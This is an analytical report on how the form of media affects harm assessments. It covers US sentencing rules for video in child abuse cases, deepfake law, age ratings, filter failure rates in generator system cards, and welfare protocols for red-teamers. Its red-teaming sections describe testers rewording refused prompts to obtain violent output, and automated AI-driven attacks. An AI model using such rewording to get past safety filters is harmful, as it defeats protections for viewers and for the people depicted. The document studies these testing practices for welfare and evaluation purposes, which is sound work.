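The Commission decided that a video should count as more than one image because it contains several. It wanted a single video to fall in the middle of the two-level bracket, so it counted each video as 75 images.

Under the rule, one video adds two levels, which lengthens the recommended sentence by a little under a quarter. Eight videos add five levels, the table's maximum. The rule therefore doesn't make the sentence 75 times as long for a video as for a photograph, or imply that a video does 75 times as much harm.

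### Whether each frame counts as an image

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous. Defendants have since argued that the word "image" is clear and that courts should therefore ignore the commentary.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *United States v. Phillips*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sentencing Enhancement Rule for Child Pornography Video Upheld* (2022), the defendant challenged the 75-image rule after being sentenced to more than 12 years in prison. Two of the three judges found "image" ambiguous and upheld the rule. The third, Judge Larsen, agreed with the outcome but thought that an image in a video plainly means a frame.

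The Third Circuit adopted Larsen's view. Haggerty had 92 stills and eight videos on one tablet, which came to 692 images under the rule that counts each video as 75. He wanted each video to count as one image, for a total of 100. Smith held that each frame counts as an image, relying mainly on dictionary definitions. The prosecution had offered to show that Haggerty's two tablets held 624 seconds of abuse, or 14,976 frames. The court sent the case back for resentencing, although Haggerty would probably get the same five-level increase.

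The Eleventh Circuit agreed a year later in *United States of America versus Karl Patrick Kluge* (Lagoa, 2025). The government had objected that a slow-motion camera might record 1,000 frames a second, so two people with footage of the same event could face very different counts. Lagoa replied that the person with more frames possesses more material.

A federal trial court in Virginia reached a third answer in 2025. In *United States of America v. Hasson Julian Roberts*, it held that a whole video is one image, because the statute lists photographs, films, videos and pictures side by side. Roberts had 13 pictures and 127 videos, which counted as 9,538 images under the 75-image rule but 140 under the court's reading. His recommended range fell from 97–120 months to 70–87, and the judge sentenced him to 40 months, below that range.

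Suppose a defendant has a single one-minute clip, at 30 frames a second, in which abuse is visible throughout, and the case otherwise resembles Roberts's.

| Reading | Images counted | Levels added | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video is one image (Roberts) | 1 | 0 | 57–71 months |
| One video is 75 images (Phillips) | 75 | 2 | 70–87 months |
| Each frame is an image (Haggerty, Kluge) | 1,800 | 5 | 97–120 months |

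The last two readings differ by more than two years in prison at the bottom of the range. The difference matters most to people with only a few videos, because eight videos bring the maximum increase under either reading unless the clips are extremely short.

Counting frames also makes small differences in length matter. The *Phillips* majority, which *United States of America v. Hasson Julian Roberts* quotes, calculated that 25 seconds of video at 24 frames a second would bring the maximum increase. Less than half a second would bring the minimum. A standard generated clip of 15 to 30 seconds would therefore add four or five levels by itself.

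None of these counts would be a good measure of psychological harm. A higher frame rate multiplies the images in a clip without adding events, and viewers may not notice the change. Under the 75-image rule, a one-second clip and an hour-long film count the same. As the Virginia court complained, nine photographs of horrendous abuse add no levels for quantity, while a video shorter than a second adds two. The guidelines do add levels for violence and for very young victims, but separately from the image count.

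Both Smith and Lagoa quote an earlier ruling that videos "cause more harm and so should be weighed much more heavily" than photographs, but neither cites research for this. Their decisions rest on the meaning of a word and on Congress's aim of punishing people according to the amount of material they have. The harm at issue is also to the people whose abuse was recorded, rather than to viewers. Seven people whose abuse appeared in Roberts's files gave statements to the court and claimed compensation for the continuing harm of having others possess and watch the material.

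### The rule after the 2026 amendments

The commentary still contains the 75-image rule. Until 2025, it also said that a video much longer than five minutes might justify a higher sentence. The Commission removed that provision from the 2025 manual, along with nearly all others of its kind. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) explains that judges had largely stopped using these provisions and were adjusting sentences under their general statutory powers instead. So the Commission doesn't seem to have decided that length is unimportant.

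The Commission then sent Congress seven more amendments, due to take effect on 1 November 2026. Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2026), an overview of all seven, mentions no change to how images are counted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Offenses Involving Commercial Sex Acts and Sexual Exploitation of Minors* (2026) still gives the 75-image rule, citing *Phillips* in support and *Haggerty* against it.

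The number of images in a video therefore still depends on where the court sits. In April 2026 the Eleventh Circuit applied *Kluge* and found that a trial judge was wrong to use the 75-image rule. The guidelines are only advisory, however. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 57% of sentences for these offences in fiscal year 2025 were variances, meaning that the judge used general sentencing powers to choose a sentence outside the recommended range.

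### Realism as a legal threshold

Under other laws, realism determines whether an image is covered at all. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images without the consent of the person shown. It covers a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it indistinguishable from an authentic depiction of the person shown. The same test applies to videos and still images. The Act's sponsors said this test would keep the law within the First Amendment's limits on restricting speech.

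This threshold would probably exclude crude collages, even when everyone can tell whose face they show. It makes more sense if the main harm comes from people believing the image than if the main harm is humiliation.

Federal law on child sexual abuse material has a similar threshold for computer-generated images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on images that merely appeared to show children, partly because they could be made without abusing a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a ban on computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings from that definition. Congress worried that defendants would claim that photographs of real abuse were computer-generated, leaving prosecutors to prove otherwise. This concern about evidence would apply even if realistic images upset viewers no more than cartoons.

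Obscene drawings of child abuse are illegal under a separate offence. The guidelines manual sets the same starting level, 18, for possessing them as for possessing photographs. Realism therefore affects which offence applies and what prosecutors must prove, but not the starting level for the sentence.

The law in England and Wales sets lower maximum penalties for less realistic images of child sexual abuse. Making or sharing photographs or "pseudo-photographs" (images that appear to be photographs) carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing them carries up to five. Possessing a non-photographic image, such as a drawing or an obvious computer graphic, carries up to three years under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The image's origin also matters, because a tracing of a photograph counts as a photograph even if it looks like a drawing.

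When the British government consulted on the offence for drawings in 2007, it said it knew of no research on whether such images led to abuse. It relied on the view of police and child-welfare groups that they reinforce harmful attitudes to children. The lower maximum sentence is therefore poor evidence that drawings affect viewers less.

Judges in England and Wales also take motion into account, but without a fixed rate for converting video into still images. The Sentencing Council's guideline sorts images into three categories by the sexual activity they show, and the category sets the starting point for the sentence. The guideline then lists "collection includes moving images" among the factors that can increase the sentence. This approach fits the experiments on matched scenes better than counting frames does. It also lets judges give motion very different weights.

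### Sound without pictures

Most of these laws don't cover audio alone. The Take It Down Act and the federal definition of child sexual abuse material both require a visual depiction, and the British offences require a photograph, a film or another image. A video's soundtrack may affect how serious a court considers the video, but under the 75-image rule, a silent video counts the same as one with sound. A fake sexual recording made with someone's cloned voice would fall outside all of these laws, although the person who made it might still be guilty of harassment or blackmail.

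Obscenity law extends to sound. Britain's Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers sound recordings, and the American guidelines have a separate section for obscene telephone calls made for a commercial purpose. The starting level for those calls is 12, compared with 10 for mailing obscene material. The section was aimed at "dial-a-porn" businesses and obscene broadcasts, so the higher level doesn't show that the Commission thinks sound is worse than pictures.

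That section also added four levels if a child received the call. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) delete this increase. Resch reports that the Commission was removing provisions that no court had applied in five years, so the deletion doesn't imply a finding that obscene audio is harmless to children.

### Age ratings

Film classifiers come closer to judging how form affects viewers, because they assess a film's impact on its audience. Australia's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films* (2012) grade impact from very mild, which earns a G rating, to very high, which leads to a ban. The grading is partly meant to protect children from material likely to harm or disturb them.

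The guidelines say a scene may have more impact if it is prolonged, repeated often, "realistic, rather than stylised", or shown in greater detail, for example through close-ups or slow motion. Lighting, sound, colour, resolution and image size can also increase its impact. The guidelines also say that a spoken reference, for example to sexual violence, generally has less impact than a picture of the same thing.

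Much of this list agrees with the experiments on picture size, blurring and drawings, but the evidence for duration is weaker. The rule about speech is plausible for a passing remark, but Krans and colleagues' experiment with a film soundtrack suggests that it may not hold for a recording of a real assault.

Under the Australian guidelines, classifiers consider these features together, along with context and purpose, rather than giving each a fixed weight. A long, realistic battle in a documentary could therefore get a milder rating than a short, stylised torture scene. This approach is flexible, but two classifiers could agree on every feature and still disagree about the rating.

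PEGI, the European rating system for video games, comes closer to a fixed threshold for realism. Violence generally earns a 16 once it looks as it would in real life, while less realistic violence towards human-like characters can get a 12. The rule depends on how real the violence looks, not on whether players believe it is real, since they know that nobody is being hurt. By this standard, most generated violence that looks real would get at least a 16, even if it were labelled as artificial.

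Age ratings also have a narrower purpose than risk assessments. Raters judge whether a work, usually taken as a whole, is suitable for an audience that mostly chooses to watch. A tester who sees hundreds of unconnected clips in a week is in a very different position, even if each clip would get the same rating.

### Severity frameworks for online content

*A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) examines what makes one harm worse than another, to help moderation teams decide which reports to handle first. Over ten months, the researchers interviewed 52 people and had them sort cards describing harms. Forty were experts in areas such as moderation policy and mental health, and 12 were ordinary social media users.

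The resulting framework has four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions of severity (perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere). Modality is not one of the dimensions. The participants evidently talked a lot about who was hurt, how many people were affected and whether someone meant to do it, but form didn't emerge as a separate theme.

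This is weak evidence that form is unimportant. The participants compared many kinds of harm, such as harassment and self-injury, and the difference between a death threat and a false accusation would probably overshadow the difference between a photograph and a clip. Researchers would have to put a video and a still of the same assault on separate cards to find out whether people think form matters. Other dimensions may also include some effects of form. If a convincing video spreads further than a paragraph of text, the framework would count the difference as scale.

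The same four researchers surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (2021). People in different countries disagreed considerably about which kinds of content were worse. But in every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the most severe, so the gaps between the worst kinds were much larger than the gaps between the mildest. The survey didn't compare different forms of the same content, so its results can't be used to decide how much weight to give video.

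An assessor could give video extra weight by adding a fixed number of points to the severity score or by multiplying the score by a fixed amount. On a scale that follows people's judgements of severity, adding points would make a large proportional difference to an insult and almost none to a murder, while multiplying would change both scores by the same proportion. The American sentencing guidelines work roughly by multiplication, because each extra level lengthens the recommended sentence by about 12%, wherever the defendant starts. A company designing its own severity scale would have to choose between the two methods before deciding how large the weight should be.

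## Risk assessments of image, audio and video generators

Developers publish some of their safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards. Several treat realism, sound or a real person's likeness as a reason for extra caution. But the OpenAI and Google cards described here don't give any form of media a numerical weight, unlike the American rule that counts each video as 75 images.

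### OpenAI's tests of pictures, video and speech

The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists greater realism as a new risk because it could make sexual and political deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI tested two image models with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, including sexual content, violence and gore, self-harm and extremism. With one of the models, Sunburst, unsafe pictures got past the company's filters for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 0.64% of the violent ones.

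Those percentages probably represent very few pictures, since they are consistent with one failure in 193 sexual prompts and three in 467 violent ones. The previous model's rates were three to four times as high, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Video with sound gives a developer more to check. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. The card gives one combined result for each kind of content, so readers can't tell whether the pictures or the sound caused more failures. A transcript records words better than screams, so a filter that relied on transcripts could miss the worst part of the hammer attack. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, according to a note on *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

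Sora launched with stricter rules for videos of real people. It blocked these videos unless the person had agreed to appear, and it put the allowed ones through extra filters for nudity and graphic violence. OpenAI also set stricter limits for users who might be under 18 and for videos in Sora's public feed. In testing, its filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of unsafe sexual content that didn't. The stricter rules for real people may explain the gap, but so may differences between the test prompts.

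The rates at which violent material gets through as video (4.9%) and as pictures (0.64%) are not directly comparable. The video figure is the share of unsafe videos that the filters missed, while the picture figure is a share of all test prompts, most of which led to a harmless picture. The table's middle column gives a fairer comparison by leaving out those prompts.

| Kind of content | Unsafe pictures shown, as a share of all prompts | Unsafe pictures shown, as a share of unsafe or blocked attempts | Unsafe videos missed by Sora 2's filters |
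|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 0.6% | 4.0% without a likeness, 1.6% with one |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Counted this way, most of the gap for violence disappears, and for self-harm the image filters did worse than the video filters. The comparison is still rough, because the prompts differed, the tests were about a year apart, and some of the blocked image requests might have produced something harmless. It gives no good reason to think video is generally harder to filter.

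The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time. The tests covered impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices, self-harm and scams. Testers found that the models already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on problems such as sexual content and emotional reliance. This finding gives little reassurance about products built to copy voices, such as ElevenLabs' Eleven v4.

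OpenAI warns that its voice scores are "not prevalence weighted". It deliberately chose difficult cases, so a 5% failure rate in the test would not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. The same is true of the picture tests. An assessor therefore can't calculate how many harmful outputs reach people by multiplying these rates by a product's total use.

### Google and xAI

*Veo*, Google's technical report on the video generator Veo 3, describes release tests that are "standardized by modality", with each form of media tested separately. A team outside model development runs the tests, which cover child sexual abuse, harassment, deepfakes, sexually explicit content, and violence and gore, among other harms. Google reports that it found violations and fixed specific problems before launch, but gives no failure rates.

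The report also describes how people can get harmful video by accident. Someone who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" might want a news-style scene and get extreme gore instead. A still image could surprise them in the same way.

Google found that Veo 3 could turn a picture into quite a good deepfake, but that dedicated tools made better ones, particularly when the person spoke. A year later, when Google launched Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026, it held back speech editing and a mode for creating avatars, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). So Google, like OpenAI, has restricted a product because of likeness and voice without saying how much each one matters.

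Google DeepMind's shorter model cards give less detail. For *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), it reports only that it saw no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists the company's standard policies, including a ban on medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The ban is an odd priority for an image generator, which suggests that Google starts from one set of rules for every medium. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists newer cards for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, from November 2026, and for its Gemini 3.8 voice models, from September.

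The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (xAI, 2026) covers a model that produces only text, so it does not test the output of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. In its risk framework, xAI (2026) names four main areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Sexual and violent media are not among them, though xAI leaves room to assess other risks.

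Outside organisations have filled part of this gap. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Grok offers text, voice, pictures and video, so an overall rating can't show which an engineer should fix first. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Canada's privacy commissioner found xAI had broken privacy law by launching its image tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset".

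Companies' risk assessments are hard to compare. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found no standard way of reporting results. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. If violent still images are quicker to make than violent videos, a short exercise could find many more still images for that reason alone.

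### Harm that appears only across frames

A filter that checks each frame of a video separately might let through a clip of an attack, because the attack may be clear only from the order of the frames and the movement between them. For example, one frame could show a man lifting a hammer and a later frame could show his neighbour lying on the stairs. Seen separately, the first could come from a video about home repairs and the second from a video about a fall.

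Google describes a similar problem with captions. The words "image of a pig" and an ordinary video of a person from a marginalised group are each harmless, but they are insulting together. Google therefore uses a classifier that evaluates the words and the video together.

In *EmoTrace-Bench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show how a benchmark can score whole clips, although they studied emotional expression, not safety. They gave 448 prompts to 12 video generators and used another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the 5,376 resulting videos from eight frames a second and any sound. The model judged whether each video expressed the intended emotion, how strongly, and which of ten features contributed. Two of these features, movement and the ordering of events, don't exist in a single frame. As a check, people labelled 1,120 of the videos, and their labels broadly agreed with the model's.

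A safety benchmark could work much the same way. An evaluator would judge the whole clip, then its frames one at a time, then the soundtrack alone. If every frame passed and the clip failed, the harm would come from the sequence. If only the soundtrack failed, the developer would know to improve the audio filter.

Checking generated video takes more work than checking still images. In *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, points out that testers of a video model often have to assess both the pictures and the sound. A team with a fixed number of hours will therefore test fewer prompts for video than for still images, and might report fewer failures because it checked fewer outputs.

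### Counting incidents

The best-known recent incident mostly involved pictures. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 pictures that Grok generated on X around the new year, and about half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Its update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share dropped below 10% by mid-January. But Grok's own website and app still produced much more explicit images, including full nudity, so the rules evidently depended on where people used the generator.

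The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million revealing pictures, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (TechSpot, 2026). This estimate and AI Forensics' percentages cover pictures, so they don't measure how common abusive videos were. The counts in the AI Forensics update also come from before February 2026, when xAI launched a major upgrade to its video generator (eWeek, *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies*, 2026).

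"Revealing" and "minimal clothing" are also broad categories that could include both a woman who asked for a picture of herself in a bikini and a schoolgirl whose classmate made an undressed image of her without her knowledge. A count of outputs also doesn't show how many people saw each one. But three million is enough to make it risky for a company to treat still images as the minor part of the problem.

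### Three ways to include form in a score

The simplest way to account for modality is to give each type of media a fixed weight. A company might multiply the severity of a harm by 1 for a still image, 1.2 for a silent video and 1.3 for a video with sound. Two assessors would then make the same adjustment for the same output, and an outsider could check their arithmetic. However, every video with sound would get the same increase, whether it showed a cartoon scuffle or a realistic killing.

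A fixed multiplier for motion and sound, such as 1.3, can also count their effect twice. If assessors watch a clip before rating its severity, their rating already reflects the motion and the screaming. The multiplier makes sense only if assessors rate the event from a neutral description, such as "a man kills his neighbour with a hammer", without watching the clip.

The second method scores specific features regardless of medium. These could include sound, an identifiable person, graphic detail, length and autoplay. A still of a recognisable classmate in a graphic scene could then score higher than a silent clip of invented people. This method fits the evidence better, because what a scene showed mattered far more than motion in the experiments.

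The evidence is stronger for some of the five features than for others. Graphic detail has the most support, at least for harm to viewers. An identifiable person matters mainly because of the harm to that person. The effect of length is doubtful, because longer films did not reliably leave viewers with more intrusive memories. The effect of adding sound to a moving picture is still largely a guess. Autoplay is a feature of the platform rather than the generator, and it matters because people see the clip without choosing to. It also increases the number of views, so an assessor who counts views separately could count its effect twice.

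Someone still has to decide how many points each feature is worth, and adding the points assumes that each feature does the same amount of harm whatever other features are present. A scream may add a lot of harm when the attack happens off screen and hardly any when the injuries fill the screen. Wang and colleagues found that adding more emotional cues to a prompt did not consistently produce a more successful emotional video. They didn't measure harm, but their result is a reason not to assume that more features always mean a stronger effect.

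There is reason to score what the generator produces rather than what the user asks for, because a request for a horrifying clip may well produce a dull one. When Wang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that asked for weak and strong versions of the same emotion, the generators' success rate at controlling the intensity ranged from 10% to 30%.

The third method is to measure people's reactions to a sample of outputs. The developer would generate stills and clips from the same prompts, choose some at random and show them to screened volunteers, who would rate their distress and keep a diary of intrusive memories. This would test the generator's own outputs, so the developer would not have to assume that its clips affect people as photographs or Hollywood films do.

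A developer comparing people who saw clips with people who saw stills would need about 390 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If everyone rated both forms, around 40 people might be enough to detect a gap in arousal as consistent as the one Farkas and colleagues found for unpleasant scenes. But that design works badly for studying intrusive memories, because a person who has seen both versions of an attack can't easily say which one a memory came from.

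The developer also couldn't ethically show volunteers the worst outputs, which matter most. An AI evaluator could view them instead, but it would only predict how people react. The evaluator in EmoTrace-Bench judged which emotion a video expressed, which can differ greatly from what viewers feel. A clip of a man laughing as he attacks someone with a hammer might express amusement but horrify viewers. None of these measurements would cover harm to the person depicted.

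A developer can combine these methods. For example, it could test moderately upsetting outputs to see whether sound should add any points in a feature list, then repeat the tests when a new model sounds noticeably more real. This would take much less work than testing every release from scratch.

### Why two points on an arousal scale is not a multiplier

Dividing a video's arousal rating by a still's gives a weight that depends on how the rating scale is numbered. Suppose volunteers rate a still 4 and a video 6 on a scale from 1 to 9. The video's weight is then 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. If the same nine boxes were numbered from 0 to 8, the ratings would be 3 and 5, and the weight would be 1.67. If they were numbered from −4 to 4, the ratings would be −1 and 1, and the weight would be −1.

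The difference is two points wherever the numbering starts, but the ratio changes. Ratios need a scale with a true zero, such as a count of intrusions or a length in seconds. A rating of 1 for arousal means "calm", and there is no reason to think that someone who chooses 6 is six times as aroused. The steps may also be unequal, so moving from 7 to 9 might involve a much bigger change in feeling than moving from 2 to 4.

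Even with a perfect arousal scale, the assessor would need to know how arousal leads to harm. That relationship can be complicated, as Clark and colleagues' film data on mood suggest. At the rate they found, two extra points of negative mood would roughly triple the odds of having any intrusions, but the share of people affected would rise only from 84.5% to about 94%, or 1.1 times as many.

If the same relationship held for a mild clip that causes intrusions in only 10% of viewers, two extra points of mood change would raise the share to about 25%, or 2.5 times as many people. No single multiplier would be right for both cases, because the same change in mood could justify a weight of 1.1 or 2.5, depending on how upsetting the material was to begin with.

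The two-point gap is also generous. The matched experiments found differences in arousal of less than half a point.

### A worked example

A simple formula for harm to viewers is expected harm = outputs × views per output × severity × weight. Suppose a generator produces the following violent material in a month. The numbers are invented, and a severity of 8 means twice as much harm as a severity of 4.

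| | Stills | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average views per output | 500 | 100 |
| Severity per view | 4 | 4 |
| Expected harm before weighting | 2,000,000 | 80,000 |

If each still has a weight of 1, the 80,000 videos as a group outrank the 2,000,000 stills only if each video has a weight above 25. A weight of 1.3 would raise the videos' total to 104,000, about 5% of the stills' total. A weight of 75, which someone might take from the sentencing rule by misunderstanding it, would raise it to 6,000,000, three times the stills' total.

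The answer changes if the assessor ranks single outputs instead of groups. A still image has an expected harm of 500 × 4 = 2,000, and a video has 100 × 4 = 400 before weighting. A weight above 5 therefore ranks the video ahead of the still. With a weight between 5 and 25, a company would send each video to its reviewers before each still, even though the stills as a group were doing more harm.

The number of views can affect the result more than any reasonable weight. If one of the 200 videos spreads and gets 500,000 views, the videos' total rises from 80,000 to about 2,080,000, which is more than the stills' total even without the weight. A company that can't predict views to within a factor of ten gains little by debating whether the weight should be 1.2 or 1.4.

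The formula also misses harm to some people. It assigns zero harm to a picture with no views, although someone may be using that picture to blackmail the woman it shows, and even a still can do her serious harm. Multiplying by views makes little sense for her because one view by her employer may matter more than a thousand by strangers. Harm to the people depicted needs a separate calculation, as does harm to testers, who see outputs that never reach the public.

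### The case for and against separate weights

People who favour giving video extra weight in risk assessments can point to the small but consistent rise in arousal in the matched experiments. Giving it no extra weight is probably slightly too low. Writing the weight down also lets others challenge it, which they can't do when an assessor privately feels that video is worse.

Treating video and stills separately also has practical advantages. Video can fail in ways that stills can't, such as through a threatening voice or a sequence of frames that are harmless individually, and a developer that tests only stills will miss these failures. But this only justifies separate tests and results. A company can set one limit on the share of unsafe clips that get past its filters and another for stills without deciding how many stills are as harmful as one clip.

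False precision is a serious problem with numerical weights. A weight of 1.3 looks like a measurement, but the available studies can't distinguish it from 1.1 or 1.6, and for intrusions they can't rule out a weight of 1. People may forget that the figure was a guess once it is in a spreadsheet. A range would be more honest. If the ranking of risks stays the same for every weight from 1 to 2, the company doesn't need an exact value. If the ranking changes, assessors should look at the individual outputs.

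Giving video a higher weight in risk scores could also lead companies to neglect still images. Reviewers have limited time, and if they work in order of weighted score, they will reach stills last. Stills are quick to make and easy to send, and Grok's users abused people on a huge scale with stills alone. A developer could also lower its score by offering stills instead of video clips, even if users then made ten times as many stills as they would have made clips.

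A weight of 1.2 changes the order of two outputs only when their scores are within 20% of each other. Most estimates of severity or views aren't that precise, so the weight would do little to improve or worsen the ranking. A weight of 5 or 10 would often change the order, but the experiments on viewers don't support a number that large.

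## Welfare protocols for people who red-team generators

Red-teamers have to think up violent or sexual content themselves, whereas content moderators review what other people have made. To test whether a generator will depict a hammer attack, for example, a red-teamer imagines the attack, requests it, views and records the result, and tries again. If the generator refuses, the red-teamer rewords the request and has to picture the attack again. Welfare rules written for moderators cover viewing this material, but may do little to help people who also have to imagine and request it.

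### Why asking for the scene might matter

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this cycle "interactional labor". They argue that it can cause guilt and moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's values. They cite studies in which American veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, even after adjusting for how much violence they had seen.

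Typing a prompt is less like killing someone than like taking part in an experiment by Slater and colleagues, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed bodily signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text than when people could see and hear her. So seeing and hearing the victim probably makes causing simulated harm somewhat more stressful. The experiment doesn't show whether the stress lasts.

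Pendse and colleagues matched each part of the red-teaming cycle to an occupation that does something similar: actors play cruel characters, therapists think about harm, war photographers document it, and moderators see it repeatedly. They suggested adapting what those workers do to look after themselves, but did not test any protections. Their work covers only text and image generators.

Pendse and colleagues take the harms they list mostly from interviews by Zhang and colleagues and from press accounts, in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and being constantly on guard. Testers who were better at the work felt worse about themselves. However, Pendse and colleagues also cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. Pendse and colleagues seem to overstate the risk in one place, where they report that 93.1% of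 moderators had moderate to severe distress, because what appears to be the same survey put the share at about 35%.

### Studies of testers

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured testers' distress before and after a session. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many South Korean employers and families look down on these universities. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to disparage people like them.

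Distress rose (d = 1.08), so roughly six people in seven would feel worse afterwards. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise in negative mood may have come from doing a difficult task under observation. The rise was larger among participants who found the task more frustrating. Insults about a person's own background also differ from violence against an invented stranger. But everything the participants saw was text, so a company can't assume text testers need no protection.

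One participant felt ashamed even though none of his attacks produced a harmful output, because he had spent the session trying to make ChatGPT agree that people like him were inferior. Someone who spends an hour asking for a rape scene and gets only refusals might react similarly, and a limit on viewing time would not prevent that.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. The researchers write that the mental toll is "particularly acute" for people who work with images and video, but the interview extract they quote in support is about long hours of repetitive labelling. Only two participants tested video. The interviews are weak evidence that images or video are worse for workers than text, and no evidence that video is worse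 than still images.

Neither study was designed to show how common distress is among testers. Measuring that would take a survey of testers from many companies about what they asked the generators to make as well as what they saw.

Companies increasingly use one AI model to attack another, so people don't have to think up and write the requests themselves. Someone usually still reads or watches a sample of the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that these reviewers face exposure similar to that of manual testers. Its researchers had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm, but they didn't measure how this affected them. Reviewers of automated tests probably feel less guilt than manual testers because they didn't write the requests, but they may see far more material in an hour.

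### What workers are told beforehand

Many people do this work as short online tasks, so the task description may be the only warning they get. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks. Nine of them had asked workers to write prompts meant to produce harmful output. Some designers named the content and described how it might make people feel. Others wrote only that the material might be sensitive, or added keywords such as "toxicity".

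Some designers kept warnings vague because they worried that detail would influence workers' answers or put too many people off. Others thought that workers gave better answers when they knew what to expect. Both groups relied mostly on their own judgement. One designer said that nothing would happen to anyone who ignored their company's rules on warnings.

Feedback can miss the people who were most upset. One designer said their platform showed its feedback form only to workers who finished the task, and another had built a pop-up for those who tried to leave. A third learned how upsetting a task was only when a worker said it had given him PTSD.

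Qian and colleagues interviewed designers rather than workers, so their study can't show whether better warnings reduce harm. A warning still lets people decline, which is a good enough reason to give one. For generated media, the warning should probably state the form as well as the subject, because a tester who is willing to read about an assault may not be willing to hear one.

### Protections and the evidence for them

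Kim and colleagues published an unusually full protocol. They screened applicants for signs of trauma and excluded seven who reported symptoms such as being constantly on guard. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards, participants did a five-minute breathing exercise, had a debriefing, and received contact details for free counselling.

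The results don't show whether the protocol worked. The researchers took their second set of measurements before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so neither could have affected the scores. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the study had no comparison group without protections, so it can't show whether the protocol was the reason.

Screening has some indirect support, because people with PTSD had more intrusions than people without it after seeing pictures. But screening suits a one-off study better than a job, since applicants who need the money may hide their history, and refusing to hire them over it may be unlawful in some places.

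Opt-outs hardly need a trial to justify them, since someone who stops will see less of the material. But they only help if people feel able to use them. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues left ten minutes early and lost nothing. One designer interviewed by Qian and colleagues also let workers leave whenever they liked, but those who left lost their pay. Under that rule, a worker 50 minutes into an hour-long task has a strong reason to watch ten more minutes of violence.

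Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators said that they watched without sound and shrank images, and that sound made material affect them much more. The experiments on picture size and sound partly support these measures, but no trial has tested either one on red-teamers. Both are easy enough to provide that they are worth offering anyway, with a button to restore the sound or size when a decision depends on it.

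Muting doesn't help someone who is testing a voice generator. Reading a transcript first would give the tester some warning of what is coming, but it wouldn't show whether the voice sounds like a real person in pain.

Experiments contradict some of the other advice. Pendse and colleagues repeat the advice to imagine bulletproof glass, but this did not reduce anxiety or intrusions in McDonough and colleagues' trial. Qian and colleagues list greyscale and blur among the available protections, but a randomised trial found no benefit from them. Qian and colleagues also list playing Tetris after a task. James and colleagues found that the game could reduce intrusive memories, but their volunteers had watched one film and did not have to watch another the next day.

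Other suggestions haven't been tested on this kind of work. Pendse and colleagues propose that testers adopt routines for stepping out of a role, as actors do, for example by using a separate computer profile for red-teaming. This seems a sensible response to guilt about playing an attacker, which muting and small windows don't address, but its effect on that guilt is unknown.

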